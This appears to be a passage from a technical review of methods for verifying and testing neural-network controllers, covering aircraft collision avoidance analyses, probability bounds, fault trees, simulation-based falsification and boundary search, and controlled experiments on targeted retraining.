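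Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters produced about 17 collisions on average, or 11 per million. With changing altitude, there was about one collision in 21 million encounters. For comparison, network 2_1, one of the five that run at equal altitude, violates the property about a distant, slow intruder on roughly 0.75% of its inputs. The collision rates and the violation rate all come from uniform draws rather than real traffic, so they are not failure rates in service.

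The simulations also missed whole kinds of collision. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, every collision involved an intruder flying faster than 927 feet per second, so the simulations found nothing like the collision at 390 feet per second. Backward analysis finds such cases, even if random encounters rarely lead to them, because it starts from the collision.

Bak and Tran's method can also prove safety, within limits. They restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, and found no collision. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, so an engineer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. When Bak and Tran lowered the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

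An earlier forward analysis by other researchers needed 227 processor hours to prove safety for a simpler horizontal system at one fixed pair of speeds. It had to examine 74 million cells, most of them presumably far from a collision. Bak and Tran's method covered the same speeds on the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute, on a server with 128 virtual processors.

### Safety without a time limit

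Many closed-loop tools follow the system for a fixed number of seconds, but a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids the time limit by choosing a different safety property. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each state, and an existing proof that any controller that keeps to the envelope will never crash.

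The braking car shows how this works. Call a state recoverable if the distance to the wall is greater than v²/(2B), so that full braking would still prevent a crash. The envelope allows the controller to hold its speed for T seconds only if the next state would also be recoverable:

d − vT > v²/(2B)

With the numbers above, this gives d > 20 metres, which is the right rule from the example. If the car starts in a recoverable state and every action keeps it in one, it can never hit the wall. A verifier then only needs to check one decision at a time, confirming that the network chooses an allowed action in every recoverable state. With a property of this kind, an empty unsafe region does mean that no crash can occur, provided the model of the machine is right.

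The formula contains v², but most verifiers handle only linear conditions. The second method, Mosaic, encloses the curved boundary between straight lines and splits the problem into linear parts that an ordinary verifier can check. Because the lines don't fit the curve exactly, some counterexamples may not be real. Mosaic therefore checks each candidate region against the original formula, which is relatively easy because the network is linear within that region. In the aircraft study, a simple way of splitting the problem could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

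That study used networks that give vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", with a separate network for each previous advisory. The intruding aircraft flew level. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for all time. The other six had counterexamples, and Teuber and colleagues listed every region of them, from 5,259 in one network to 49,428 in another. In one example, the advice switched from a climb to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

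The number of regions depends partly on how finely the network divides its input space, so it is not a measure of danger. A state in one of these regions may not lead to a collision, since an action outside the envelope only removes the guarantee. The two safe results exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

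Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusts of wind. They proved the network unsafe in large parts of its input space, but it performed very well on average because only unlikely wind patterns exposed the fault.

### A bound on the probability of collision

When pilots and intruders can behave unpredictably, a yes-or-no analysis usually finds some sequence of events, however improbable, that ends in a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision. Its first author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of the Reluplex paper. The paper studies VerticalCAS, an open-source system for vertical advice loosely modelled on the ACAS X family.

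They divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each one. Cells that overlap the collision states get a probability of 1. The calculation then works backwards from these cells. For each cell c, it takes the worst advisory a that the network could give there and the worst cell that each random outcome could lead to:

P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ × (highest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

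Suppose that after one possible advisory, 80% of outcomes lead to cells with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, and the other 20% lead to cells with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. Using the higher probability in each pair gives a bound of 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064. If the only other possible advisory gives 0.05, the cell gets the larger value, 0.064. The true probability may be well below this bound, but it can't be above it under the assumed motion model.

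That model includes pilot error. The aircraft responds one second late. After any advisory other than "clear of conflict", it has a 20% chance each second of accelerating in the wrong direction. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or keep its vertical speed. With 40 seconds left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 6.05% from any starting state, and at most 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

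The bound depends heavily on the size of the cells. In a smaller test with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 100%, which is uninformative. Splitting the cells where the next state mattered most reduced the bound to 37.2% with 2.3 million cells and to 3.05% with 8.9 million. The network stayed the same throughout, and the bound fell only because fewer states were undecided.

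The 6.05% applies to the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast with the intruder about 660 feet below. To get a failure rate per encounter, an engineer would need traffic records showing how often encounters begin in each state. The accuracy of that rate would also depend on how well the assumed 20% matches what pilots do.

### Fault trees

Engineers often cannot model the whole machine in this way, particularly when it includes a camera. They may instead use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard down to the component failures that could cause it. American aviation and nuclear regulators require such analysis, according to *PFL* (2023), which describes a logic for fault trees. The failure above an OR gate occurs if any of the failures below it occurs, while an AND gate requires all of them. If the failures are rare and independent, their probabilities approximately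 add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives an example of an AND gate, in which a patient gets the wrong prescription only if the model's output is wrong and the doctors fail to notice. But a second check can cause other failures. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) analyses a braking system with an added detector for unfamiliar inputs. The car then misses an obstacle only if the detector also fails to intervene, but every false alarm from the detector makes the car brake unnecessarily.

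*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies a fault tree to an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward camera so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network processes 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

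Working down from the safety target for the whole function, the fault tree allows this part of the system to miss two signs in 10,000. If p is the probability of a miss on one image and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Pai sets the limit for p at 0.1. The formula then gives about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is four times better than the target. A network that fails on one image in ten would seem to be good enough.

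### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The 12 images show the same sign from the same aircraft within a few seconds, so if low sun or a dirty lens hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. The aircraft's approach traces a path through the input space, and the system misses the sign when seven of the 12 images on that path lie in the unsafe region. The formula works if the region is made up of small, scattered patches that the path hits at random, but not if it is a single block that contains the whole path.

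Three hypothetical networks with the same error rate per image show the difference:

| How the misses occur | Misses per image | Missed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% of images on 1% of approaches, 9.2% on the rest | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| On all 12 images or none | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The target failure rate is one in 5,000. The network in the middle row exceeds it by a factor of 50, and the one in the last row by a factor of 500. With an average miss rate of 10% per image, the system can meet the target only if fewer than about one approach in 6,700 has the persistent kind of error.

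Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the independence condition is not met, but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements, and that engineers must test the finished system on realistic, correlated images without using the formula. This defence holds only if they test the requirement for whole signs directly, which would reveal persistent misses. All three networks in the table satisfy the 10% limit per image, so checking that limit alone would not reveal them.

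Testing how often the system misses a sign takes far more data than testing its error rate per image. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to measure the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. If that many images came from complete approaches, they would cover only about 2,200 signs, and a system that just met the target would miss fewer than one of those on average. By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to be 95% confident that the system meets the target.

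The pilot is meant to see the sign too, so the aircraft enters the restricted area only if both the pilot and the system miss it. Multiplying the probabilities of these two misses again assumes they are independent, but low sun can dazzle the pilot and the camera at the same time.

Persistence also determines which errors are worth removing. If retraining the network in the middle row eliminates every miss on the 99% of ordinary approaches, the error rate per image falls from 10% to 0.9%, but the system still misses about one sign in 100. If retraining instead makes the bad 1% of approaches like the others, the error rate per image falls only from 10% to 9.2%, but missed signs fall from one in 100 to about one in 35,000. The first retraining reduces errors per image 11 times as much as the second, even though it hardly reduces missed signs.

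## Searching for unsafe regions in simulation

For a system that steers by camera, the volume of the unsafe region in pixel space is a poor measure of safety, because almost all possible images look like random static. A violation rate over the whole pixel space would mostly measure how the network reacts to static, which no working camera records. Distance between images is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, darkening every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 39, though a pilot would barely notice. A black speck ten pixels wide and ten high moves it by at most 17, but could hide the line that the aircraft is following.

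Engineers instead describe the region by scenario variables, such as the machine's starting position, its speed, the weather and the time of day. A simulator produces a run from each setting of these variables by drawing the camera images, passing them to the network and moving the machine as the controller commands. The safety property applies to the whole run, for example "stay within 40 feet of the centreline", and the unsafe region is the set of settings whose runs violate it.

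Scenario variables also make the operating distribution easier to estimate. Airport records show how often aircraft taxi at three in the afternoon, but there are no such records for a particular pattern of pixels. However, the result covers only what the variables can express, so if none of them represents dirt on the lens, the simulations will not include it.

### Falsification step by step

A single simulated run of a taxiing aircraft takes about three minutes, according to He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. At that speed, trying every combination of ten values for each of five variables would take 100,000 runs, or about 208 days. Falsification uses far fewer runs by concentrating on settings where failure seems close. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the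 State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 papers on rare and dangerous situations for self-driving vehicles. They found that researchers who try to identify such situations usually combine a search algorithm with a simulator, because road tests are dangerous, expensive and unlikely to produce the rare cases.

The method has three parts:

1. **A score for closeness to failure.** For the 40-foot rule, the score could be 40 minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline in feet. A negative score means a violation.
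2. **An optimiser that lowers the score.** It looks at the scores so far and chooses the next setting to simulate. A genetic algorithm, for example, combines and randomly alters the settings with the lowest scores.
3. **A stopping rule.** The search may end at the first violation, after a fixed number of runs, or when the score stops falling.

Suppose an aircraft that starts on the centreline at 9 am strays 12 feet, for a score of 28. At 11 am it strays 15 feet, for a score of 25, and when it starts ten feet to the right it strays 31 feet, for a score of 9. The optimiser then combines the two changes, and the aircraft strays 44 feet, for a score of −4, which marks a counterexample. If the score had recorded only "safe" or "unsafe", the first three runs would have had the same score and given the optimiser no direction to search in.

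If the search ends without finding a violation, the system may still have an unsafe region. The optimiser can get stuck at a setting where every small change raises the score, even though the system would fail at a distant setting. The optimiser may also be lowering the wrong score, as happened with the stunt-driving controller described below.

### Searching for the border

An engineer who has to decide when the system may operate needs more than a counterexample, namely the border between safe and unsafe settings.

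With one variable, the engineer can find a border by repeated halving. If a run at 9 am is safe and one at 3 pm is not, the next run is at noon. If that is safe, the border lies between noon and 3 pm, and the next run is at 1:30 pm. Six runs narrow the six-hour gap to less than six minutes. But this search finds only one border. If the system also fails at 7 am, the search misses the border between 7 am and 9 am.

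With several variables, the border is a curve or a surface, and halving along every possible line would take too many runs. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses a statistical model to choose them:

1. It fits a fast approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate model, to the results so far. The surrogate consists of many decision trees, with a simple formula in each part of the space. The differences between the trees show how uncertain a prediction is.
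2. It rates possible next settings by how much they would improve the surrogate, favouring those near the predicted border.
3. It runs the simulator at the chosen setting and updates the surrogate.
4. It fits a geometric shape to the border.

*Bayesian Statistics and Uncertainty Quantification for Safety Boundary Analysis in Complex Systems* describes the last step, in which the analyst supplies candidate shapes with adjustable parameters and the method estimates those parameters from a small number of runs. An ellipse in two variables, for instance, has five parameters: two for its centre, two for its length and width, and one for its tilt. A shape described this way is much easier to read than a list of thousands of boxes.

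A simpler approach sets separate limits on each variable, which makes the safe region a box. *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection* warns that treating sensors separately can make limits too conservative and cause many false alarms. If the true safe region is a circle, the largest square inside it covers 64% of its area. With five variables, the largest cube inside a ball covers only 11% of its volume. A curved shape can fit much better, but it may enclose a pocket of unsafe settings if the analyst chooses the wrong kind.

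### A camera-guided taxiing aircraft

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (2021), He, Yu and colleagues applied SYSAI to a system that steers an aircraft down a runway. A network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer the front wheel. The researchers ran the system in the X-Plane flight simulator, which had also supplied the network's training images.

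*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes an experiment in which SYSAI varied an aircraft's starting position and heading. The network stayed the same, and only the allowed distance from the centreline changed. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with 50 feet. At 40 feet, runs that started to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs that started to the right. The researchers suggest checking the training data, the camera's position and the controller for the cause.

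The time of day also mattered. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. The training images came from 9 am, and earlier images were darker. After 1 pm, the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera. If an airport's traffic were spread evenly from 6 am to 10 pm, only a quarter of it would fall in the good period, but an operator who used the system only then would avoid the bad conditions without changing the network. The other remedy is to retrain the network on images from the bad conditions, which the next section covers.

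He and colleagues also simulated camera faults. They varied brightness and contrast together, with 1,500 images in each run. The border between good and bad settings was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast could not match it. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left off the runway. In one, the aircraft ran out of fuel and never left its starting point, which had nothing to do with the camera. An automatic search records such a run as a failure, so somebody has to look at the individual failures before attributing them to the network.

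To imitate dirt or an insect on the lens, the researchers placed a black square, ten pixels on each side, at different points in the image. It made little difference in most places, but near the horizon and near the front wheel it could make the aircraft stray badly. They suspect that the network uses the area around the wheel to find the centreline. A monitor programmed with these areas can ignore dirt elsewhere, instead of switching the network off whenever dirt appears.

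He and Schumann later compared two networks for the same task. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors further out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. An engineer who looked only at the estimates might have rejected a network that worked well enough in the closed loop.

### The hazard boundary of a learned component

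When engineers retrain a network, the border of its unsafe region may move, and they then have to search for it again. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) avoid this by leaving the network out of the search in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. They search for combinations of scenario and network output that would make the rest of the system fail, regardless of which network produced the output.

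The test system was Pylot, open-source driving software, running in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle in front. Seven variables described the scenario, including the road, the weather and the density of pedestrians. The search also replaced the obstacle detector's output with up to two invented obstacles. Eleven variables described each obstacle's type, when it appeared and disappeared, and its position in the image at the start and end, bringing the total to 29.

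Sharifi and colleagues do not assume a sharp border. Pedestrians in CARLA move at random, and two nearly identical settings can end differently. They therefore call a region unsafe if more than a chosen share of its settings fail, and look for places where the share is close to that threshold. For each setting, the method takes the runs already simulated nearby and calculates a confidence interval for the unsafe share. The score is

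greatest distance from the threshold to either end of the interval / the larger of the threshold and 1 − the threshold

In their example, the threshold is 5%. Around one setting, the unsafe share is 10% ± 5 points. The far end of that interval is 15%, ten points from the threshold, so the score is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Another setting has an unsafe share of 50% ± 10 points and scores 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. The first setting has the lower score because it is closer to the border. A setting with few simulated neighbours gets a wide interval, which worsens its score, so it is worthwhile to run more simulations around promising settings.

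A genetic algorithm could search all 29 variables together. Sharifi and colleagues split them into two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector outputs, and let the populations evolve side by side:

1. Pair members of one population with members of the other and simulate each pair.
2. Give each member the best score among its pairs.
3. Keep the best member of each population and a few others that differ from it, to serve as partners in the next round.
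4. Recombine and alter the members to produce a new generation.
5. Stop after about 1,300 simulations, or two and a half days of computing.

The researchers set the threshold at 10% and compared this method with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm. The table shows how many clearly different settings near the border each method found, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Two populations |
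|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The ordinary genetic algorithm did best under the strictest limit, probably because it concentrated its runs in a few places. The other method spread its runs out and found more parts of the border. The row for 0.10 is the most informative. At that limit, the whole interval for the unsafe share must lie between 1% and 19%. A limit of 0.20 is so loose that, with a 95% interval, a setting could qualify after ten nearby runs, all safe. No method found a setting with a score below 0.01, which would take over 4,000 simulations around a single point.

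These counts don't measure what share of the border the search found, because nobody knows the whole border. Some of the invented detector outputs may also be mistakes that no real detector would make. Sharifi and colleagues accept this because those cases would never arise when a monitor is in use. So an engineer can learn almost nothing from the volume of their unsafe region about how often a particular car would fail.

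### A stunt-driving controller outside its training conditions

In a J-turn, a driver reverses at speed, spins the car 180 degrees and drives forwards in the same direction. A learned controller called G-Maneuver performs the turn in five phases, with a fixed command for each phase and rules for when to switch. Its reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

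Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested it in CARLA over a grid of six variables:

- four kinds of weather, with different road friction
- four waiting times, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, between placing the car in the scene and starting
- four reverse speeds at which the car begins to steer
- three angles at which it begins to counter-steer
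- day or night, and three lengths of recording after the turn, which should make no difference and served as a check

Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran each of the 1,152 combinations once. The car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, in 215 trials, or 18.7%. They also required the car to be recoverable, meaning it had almost stopped rotating and sliding when the controller handed back control. That left 195 trials, or 16.9% of the total. In 299 trials, the car turned less than 30 degrees.

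The researchers conclude that the controller is reliable in the conditions of its development and unreliable outside them. The size of the drop, though, depends on what they put in the grid. The steering speed and the counter-steering angle are settings of the controller itself, which a road does not change. Six of the 12 combinations of these two settings never succeeded, and nobody would knowingly install one of them. The shortest waiting time also failed in every trial, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension after the software placed it in the scene. The published figures allow other averages:

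| Trials counted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 195 of 1,152 | 16.9% |
| Without the 0.5-second wait | 195 of 864 | 22.6% |
| Best combination of controller settings | 54 of 96 | 56% |
| Best combination, without the 0.5-second wait | 54 of 72 | 75% |

Even the last figure is well below 90.11%, so the controller loses reliability when conditions change. But the drop from 90% to 17% comes mostly from testing controller settings that work badly and a start that may occur only in a simulator. Anyone who quotes a success rate over a test space needs to state the space's variables and their ranges.

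The choice of score also mattered. The researchers' own test software had a built-in score that allowed errors of up to 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had finished. Of the 156 trials it counted as successes, only 80 passed the stricter test. It ranked one combination of settings best, with a success rate of 54.2%, although in those trials the car never completed the turn under control and only coasted round afterwards. An optimiser using this score would have treated one of the worst combinations as the safest.

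All 1,152 trials took place in simulation, with no other traffic. Fog had the lowest acceptance rate, 4.9%, but the car was already rolling at the start of the fog trials, so it is unclear whether fog caused the low rate. The simulator produced sideways forces that no tyre could generate on asphalt. The section on physical trials covers two J-turns that the researchers drove with a real car.

### From search results to a failure rate

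Chandra Shekar and colleagues also used their results to test a boundary search. The search tries the extreme values of each variable first, halves the gap wherever two results differ, probes the middle of the grid, and then traces the edge of every safe area it has found. They already had the result for every combination, so they could check what the search missed. It stopped after 631 trials, having found 181 of the 195 accepted ones. The other 14 lay in two small safe areas where every trial it sampled had failed. A search could miss a small unsafe area in the same way.

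The search accepted 181 of 631 trials, or 28.7%, compared with 16.9% for the whole grid. The controller and grid were the same, but the search ran more of its trials around the safe areas. A falsification search concentrates on failures instead, so its failure count can be far too high. If 300 of 1,000 directed runs fail, the 30% reflects which runs the optimiser selected and is almost useless as an estimate of how often the system fails in use.

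An engineer can correct for the search's uneven sampling with importance sampling, which gives a failure less weight if the search tried that setting more often than it occurs in use. But most optimisers have no usable sampling probabilities, because each choice depends on earlier results and some settings can never be selected. The engineer can instead stop the search and draw new runs from a fixed mixture, half from the operating distribution and half from the neighbourhood of known failures, so every setting that occurs in use can be selected.

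Fresh random tests are simpler. In the J-turn example, the search left 521 combinations untested. If an engineer tries 100 of them at random and three succeed, that suggests about 16 successes among the 521. Adding the 181 already found gives 197 of 1,152, or 17.1%, close to the true 16.9%.

That rate is still calculated over the grid, where fog is as common as clear weather. The acceptance rates were 20.1% in clear and in cloudy weather, 22.6% in rain and 4.9% in fog. If 80% of J-turns took place in clear or cloudy weather, 18% in rain and 2% in fog, the overall rate would be 20.2%. The waiting time and the controller's settings also need to be weighted by how often each value occurs, but drivers almost never perform J-turns, so there are hardly any records from which to estimate these shares.

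## Controlled experiments on shrinking or blocking the region

When engineers find settings where a model fails, they can retrain it on those settings, repair it, or add a mechanism that overrides it. Researchers who try one of these methods usually report fewer failures afterwards. But the improvement may not come from targeting the unsafe region. Extra training of any kind can help, and a flawed test can show an improvement where there is none.

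### What a fair test needs

A fair test of targeted retraining meets four conditions:

1. A second copy of the model gets the same amount of extra data and training, but without targeting.
2. The test cases are new, not the ones that revealed the region.
3. After the retraining, somebody searches again for failures, including in places where the old model was safe.
4. The result is a failure rate under the operating distribution.

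The second condition matters even if nobody trains on the test cases. Suppose each of 1,000 simulated drives has a 10% chance of ending in a crash, because pedestrians in the simulator move at random. About 100 drives crash. If an engineer repeats those 100 drives with the same model, about ten crash again. If the engineer had retrained the model in between, the repeat would seem to show a 90% reduction in crashes, even if the retraining did nothing.

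The third condition detects harm on other kinds of input. For example, the image classifier that learned to cope with noise but then did worse in fog would have passed a test with only noisy images.

Training also involves chance because it starts from random weights. Two runs of the same procedure can produce models with quite different failure rates, so each version needs several training runs.

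### Targeted data and ordinary data

*Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) reports an experiment on a simulated wheeled robot that included an untargeted control. The robot drives to a goal through simulated Stanford offices it has not seen before. A neural network steers it using the camera image, the robot's speed and the position of the goal.

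The researchers located the robot's weak points from recordings of its collisions:

1. A language model that can also read images, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked at the last few frames before each collision, described the scene and suggested a cause.
2. A second language model, o4-mini, sorted the suggested causes into groups. It did this several times with differently worded instructions, and a further step merged the results.
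3. The second model then assigned each collision to one of the groups.

The groups included thin objects that stick out, blank surfaces and gaps that the robot misjudged. Chakraborty and Bansal had earlier identified some of the same causes by hand, such as glass doors and featureless walls. Gupta and colleagues found the parts of the building with these features, collected extra demonstrations of good driving there, and continued training the network. For comparison, they trained it with an equal number of samples collected uniformly.

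| Extra training data | Test runs that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| 40,000 samples collected uniformly | 34% |
| 40,000 samples from failure-prone places | 18% |

Targeted data lowered the failure rate by 28 percentage points and ordinary data lowered it by 12, so targeting itself accounted for 16 points. Without the ordinary-data control, all 28 would have been attributed to targeting. Even so, the network with targeted data failed about half as often as the one with ordinary data.

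Gupta and colleagues do not state the number of test runs, so it is unclear how certain the 16-point difference is. With 100 runs for each version, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4 to 28 points. With 50 runs each, it would be about −1 to 33 points, so chance alone could explain the difference. They also don't state whether they repeated the training, and more test runs cannot show how much of the difference comes from chance variation in training.

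It is also unclear where the test runs took place. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as better robustness in conditions where the robot used to fail. If most of the tests took place near glass doors and blank walls, they would favour the network that had practised there. Suppose, hypothetically, that the percentages above apply only to failure-prone places, and that the three networks perform differently elsewhere:

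| Extra training data | Failures in failure-prone places | Failures elsewhere | Overall, if 10% of trips are in failure-prone places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 2% | 6.4% |
| Uniform | 34% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Targeted | 18% | 5% | 6.3% |

Targeting would then have almost no effect on the overall rate, and uniform data would be the better choice. Ruling this out would require tests drawn from the robot's normal trips, followed by a search for new failures.

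The researchers acknowledge that the language models may have explained some collisions wrongly. This is a minor problem for the experiment, because a wrong explanation would only direct data collection to less useful places. The failure rate is measured from the robot's test runs, not from the explanations.

### Practising where the deployed controller fails

Collision records can point to the wrong places if they come from a different version of the controller. During training in simulation, a controller usually varies its actions at random, while the simulator varies conditions such as friction. The version that engineers later install does not vary its actions at random, so it may fail in different places from the training version.

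*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) presents a method for training a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to follow 40 recorded human motions lasting 2.45 hours in total. The robot fails if its height or tilt strays too far from the recording. All the tests were in simulation. The deployed policy uses a running average of the network's weights from training.

A separate simulation runs this averaged version through all the motions, without random variation, every 125 rounds from the 1,000th round of training. It divides the recordings into six-second stretches and starts the robot four to nine seconds before each one, so the robot reaches the stretch with the small errors it has built up itself. Chen's method counts the first failure in each run and spreads that count over the second when it happened and the ten seconds before. The method then starts 15% of all practice runs from these places.

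Chen compared training with and without this check in two versions of the method. The table gives the number of failed test runs late in training, for three training runs in each case.

| Version | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 23, 22 and 10 | 2, 10 and 2 |
| Released | 10, 0 and 8 | 1, 8 and 0 |

For the earlier version, Chen registered in advance the criterion that failures had to fall by at least 40% on average, and in at least two of the three training runs. Failures fell in all three runs, and the total dropped by 75%, from 55 to 14. For the released version, the total halved from 18 to 9, but failures rose from zero to eight in one run. Chen concludes that three training runs do not establish the effect for the released version.

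Failures in the released version were already rare. Chen tested 16 late stages of each of the three training runs on all 40 motions, four times each, for a total of 7,680 test runs. The failure rate was 0.23% without the check and 0.12% with it.

The version without the check had the same number of rounds, so the comparison largely meets the first condition. Its practice was also partly targeted, because it favoured places where the training version failed or scored poorly. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of looking at the deployed version's failures as well. The check does take extra computing time. An earlier form added 20 milliseconds to rounds of 121 milliseconds, and the other version could have used that time for about a sixth more training.

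An untargeted change also reduced late failures. In each round, the controller practises on 2,048 short runs predicted by a learned model of the robot. Doubling this number cut late failures across three training runs from nine to one. This version still used the check, and in an earlier configuration the larger number made each round take 41% longer. But when computing time is available, more practice of every kind may remove as many failures as targeted practice.

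Chen also tested why one motion, in which the robot rolls on the floor and then stands up, kept failing in an earlier version:

- When the controller trained on this motion alone, it had no failures in 128 tests after round 1,250.
- When it trained on all 40 motions, the ten seconds before the difficult moment received only about 1% of practice starts. The failure rate was 19%, 3.9% and 2.3% at three late stages.
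- When Chen started 10% of practice runs in those ten seconds, the controller had no failures in 256 tests.

The controller could learn the motion but had practised it too little. Several other remedies, such as correcting the recording and training part of the time without random variation, made no difference. Each of the three results comes from a single training run.

The check and the final tests use the same 40 motions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would fail less on a new motion. These are the right test cases for a robot that performs only these motions, except that a real floor and real motors differ from simulated ones. Every version also needs a new test, because in one training run of the released method, a motion failed in all four tests at round 3,100, about 1,500 rounds after the controller had met the target of no failures.

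### Training until a search finds nothing

Many methods alternate between searching and retraining, and stop when the search finds no more failures. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, did this for simulated cars and quadrotors, which are small helicopters with four rotors. Each vehicle had to follow a set path without straying more than a fixed distance from it. The method works as follows:

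1. A slow but reliable controller, which plans each action by predicting the vehicle's motion, provides examples of good control.
2. A small neural network learns to imitate these examples.
3. A search looks for starting states from which the network leaves the permitted zone. It tries random starts and then adjusts each one in the direction that brings the vehicle closer to the edge.
4. The slow controller shows what it would have done in the states along the failed runs. The method adds these examples to the old ones, and the network trains again.

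Clavière and colleagues keep the old examples because a network trained only on recent failures could stop driving correctly elsewhere. In 44 of 50 cases, the search eventually found no failures. In the other six, it was still finding them when the researchers stopped after 25 rounds.

The experiment had no control trained on the same number of extra examples from ordinary driving, so some of the improvement could have come from having more data. For the car, training began with 200 examples and each round added 100, so a case that needed 21 rounds ended with about 2,200. Six of the 44 successful cases needed only one round, so their first networks presumably passed the search before any training on failures.

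A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Clavière and colleagues compared their directed search with 250 random starts, using networks from different points in training. For ten quadrotor networks, the random starts produced no failures, while the directed search found between 7 and 47 for each network. By the rule of three, each of these networks probably fails from fewer than 1.2% of random starts, despite the many failures the directed search found. For one car network, the directed search found no failures, but the random starts produced two and a regular grid of starts produced one. With the same search budget, that network would have passed the stopping rule despite these failures.

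A formal proof is a better final test if the system is small enough. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, trained networks called safety certificates, which mark the states of a machine that are safe. No certified state may break the safety rule, and from every certified state, a fixed backup controller must take the machine to another certified state. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in a certified state and follows the backup controller stays safe indefinitely.

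In this case, the unsafe region consists of the states that the network wrongly certifies. The researchers retrained the network on examples from this region, then used a verifier to try to prove that the region was empty. They compared two ways of finding the examples. An established method follows the network's gradients to search for individual errors. Their own method encloses groups of errors in boxes, much as RF-ProVe does, and draws examples from the boxes. They tuned both methods with the same procedure and budget. The figures are averages over three training runs.

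| Machine | State variables | Safe states certified, gradient search | Time | Safe states certified, boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Model race car | 4 | No result | Stopped at 9,000 s | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

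Boxes saved time on every machine. In the abstract, Clement and colleagues also claim larger certified regions on every machine, but the region for the pole on a cart was slightly smaller with boxes. They attribute this to the curved borders of that machine's unsafe region, which boxes fit poorly. For the pendulum and the unicycle, the gains in size are about as small as the differences between training runs. The gain is clear for the robot arm, and the race car was certified only with boxes.

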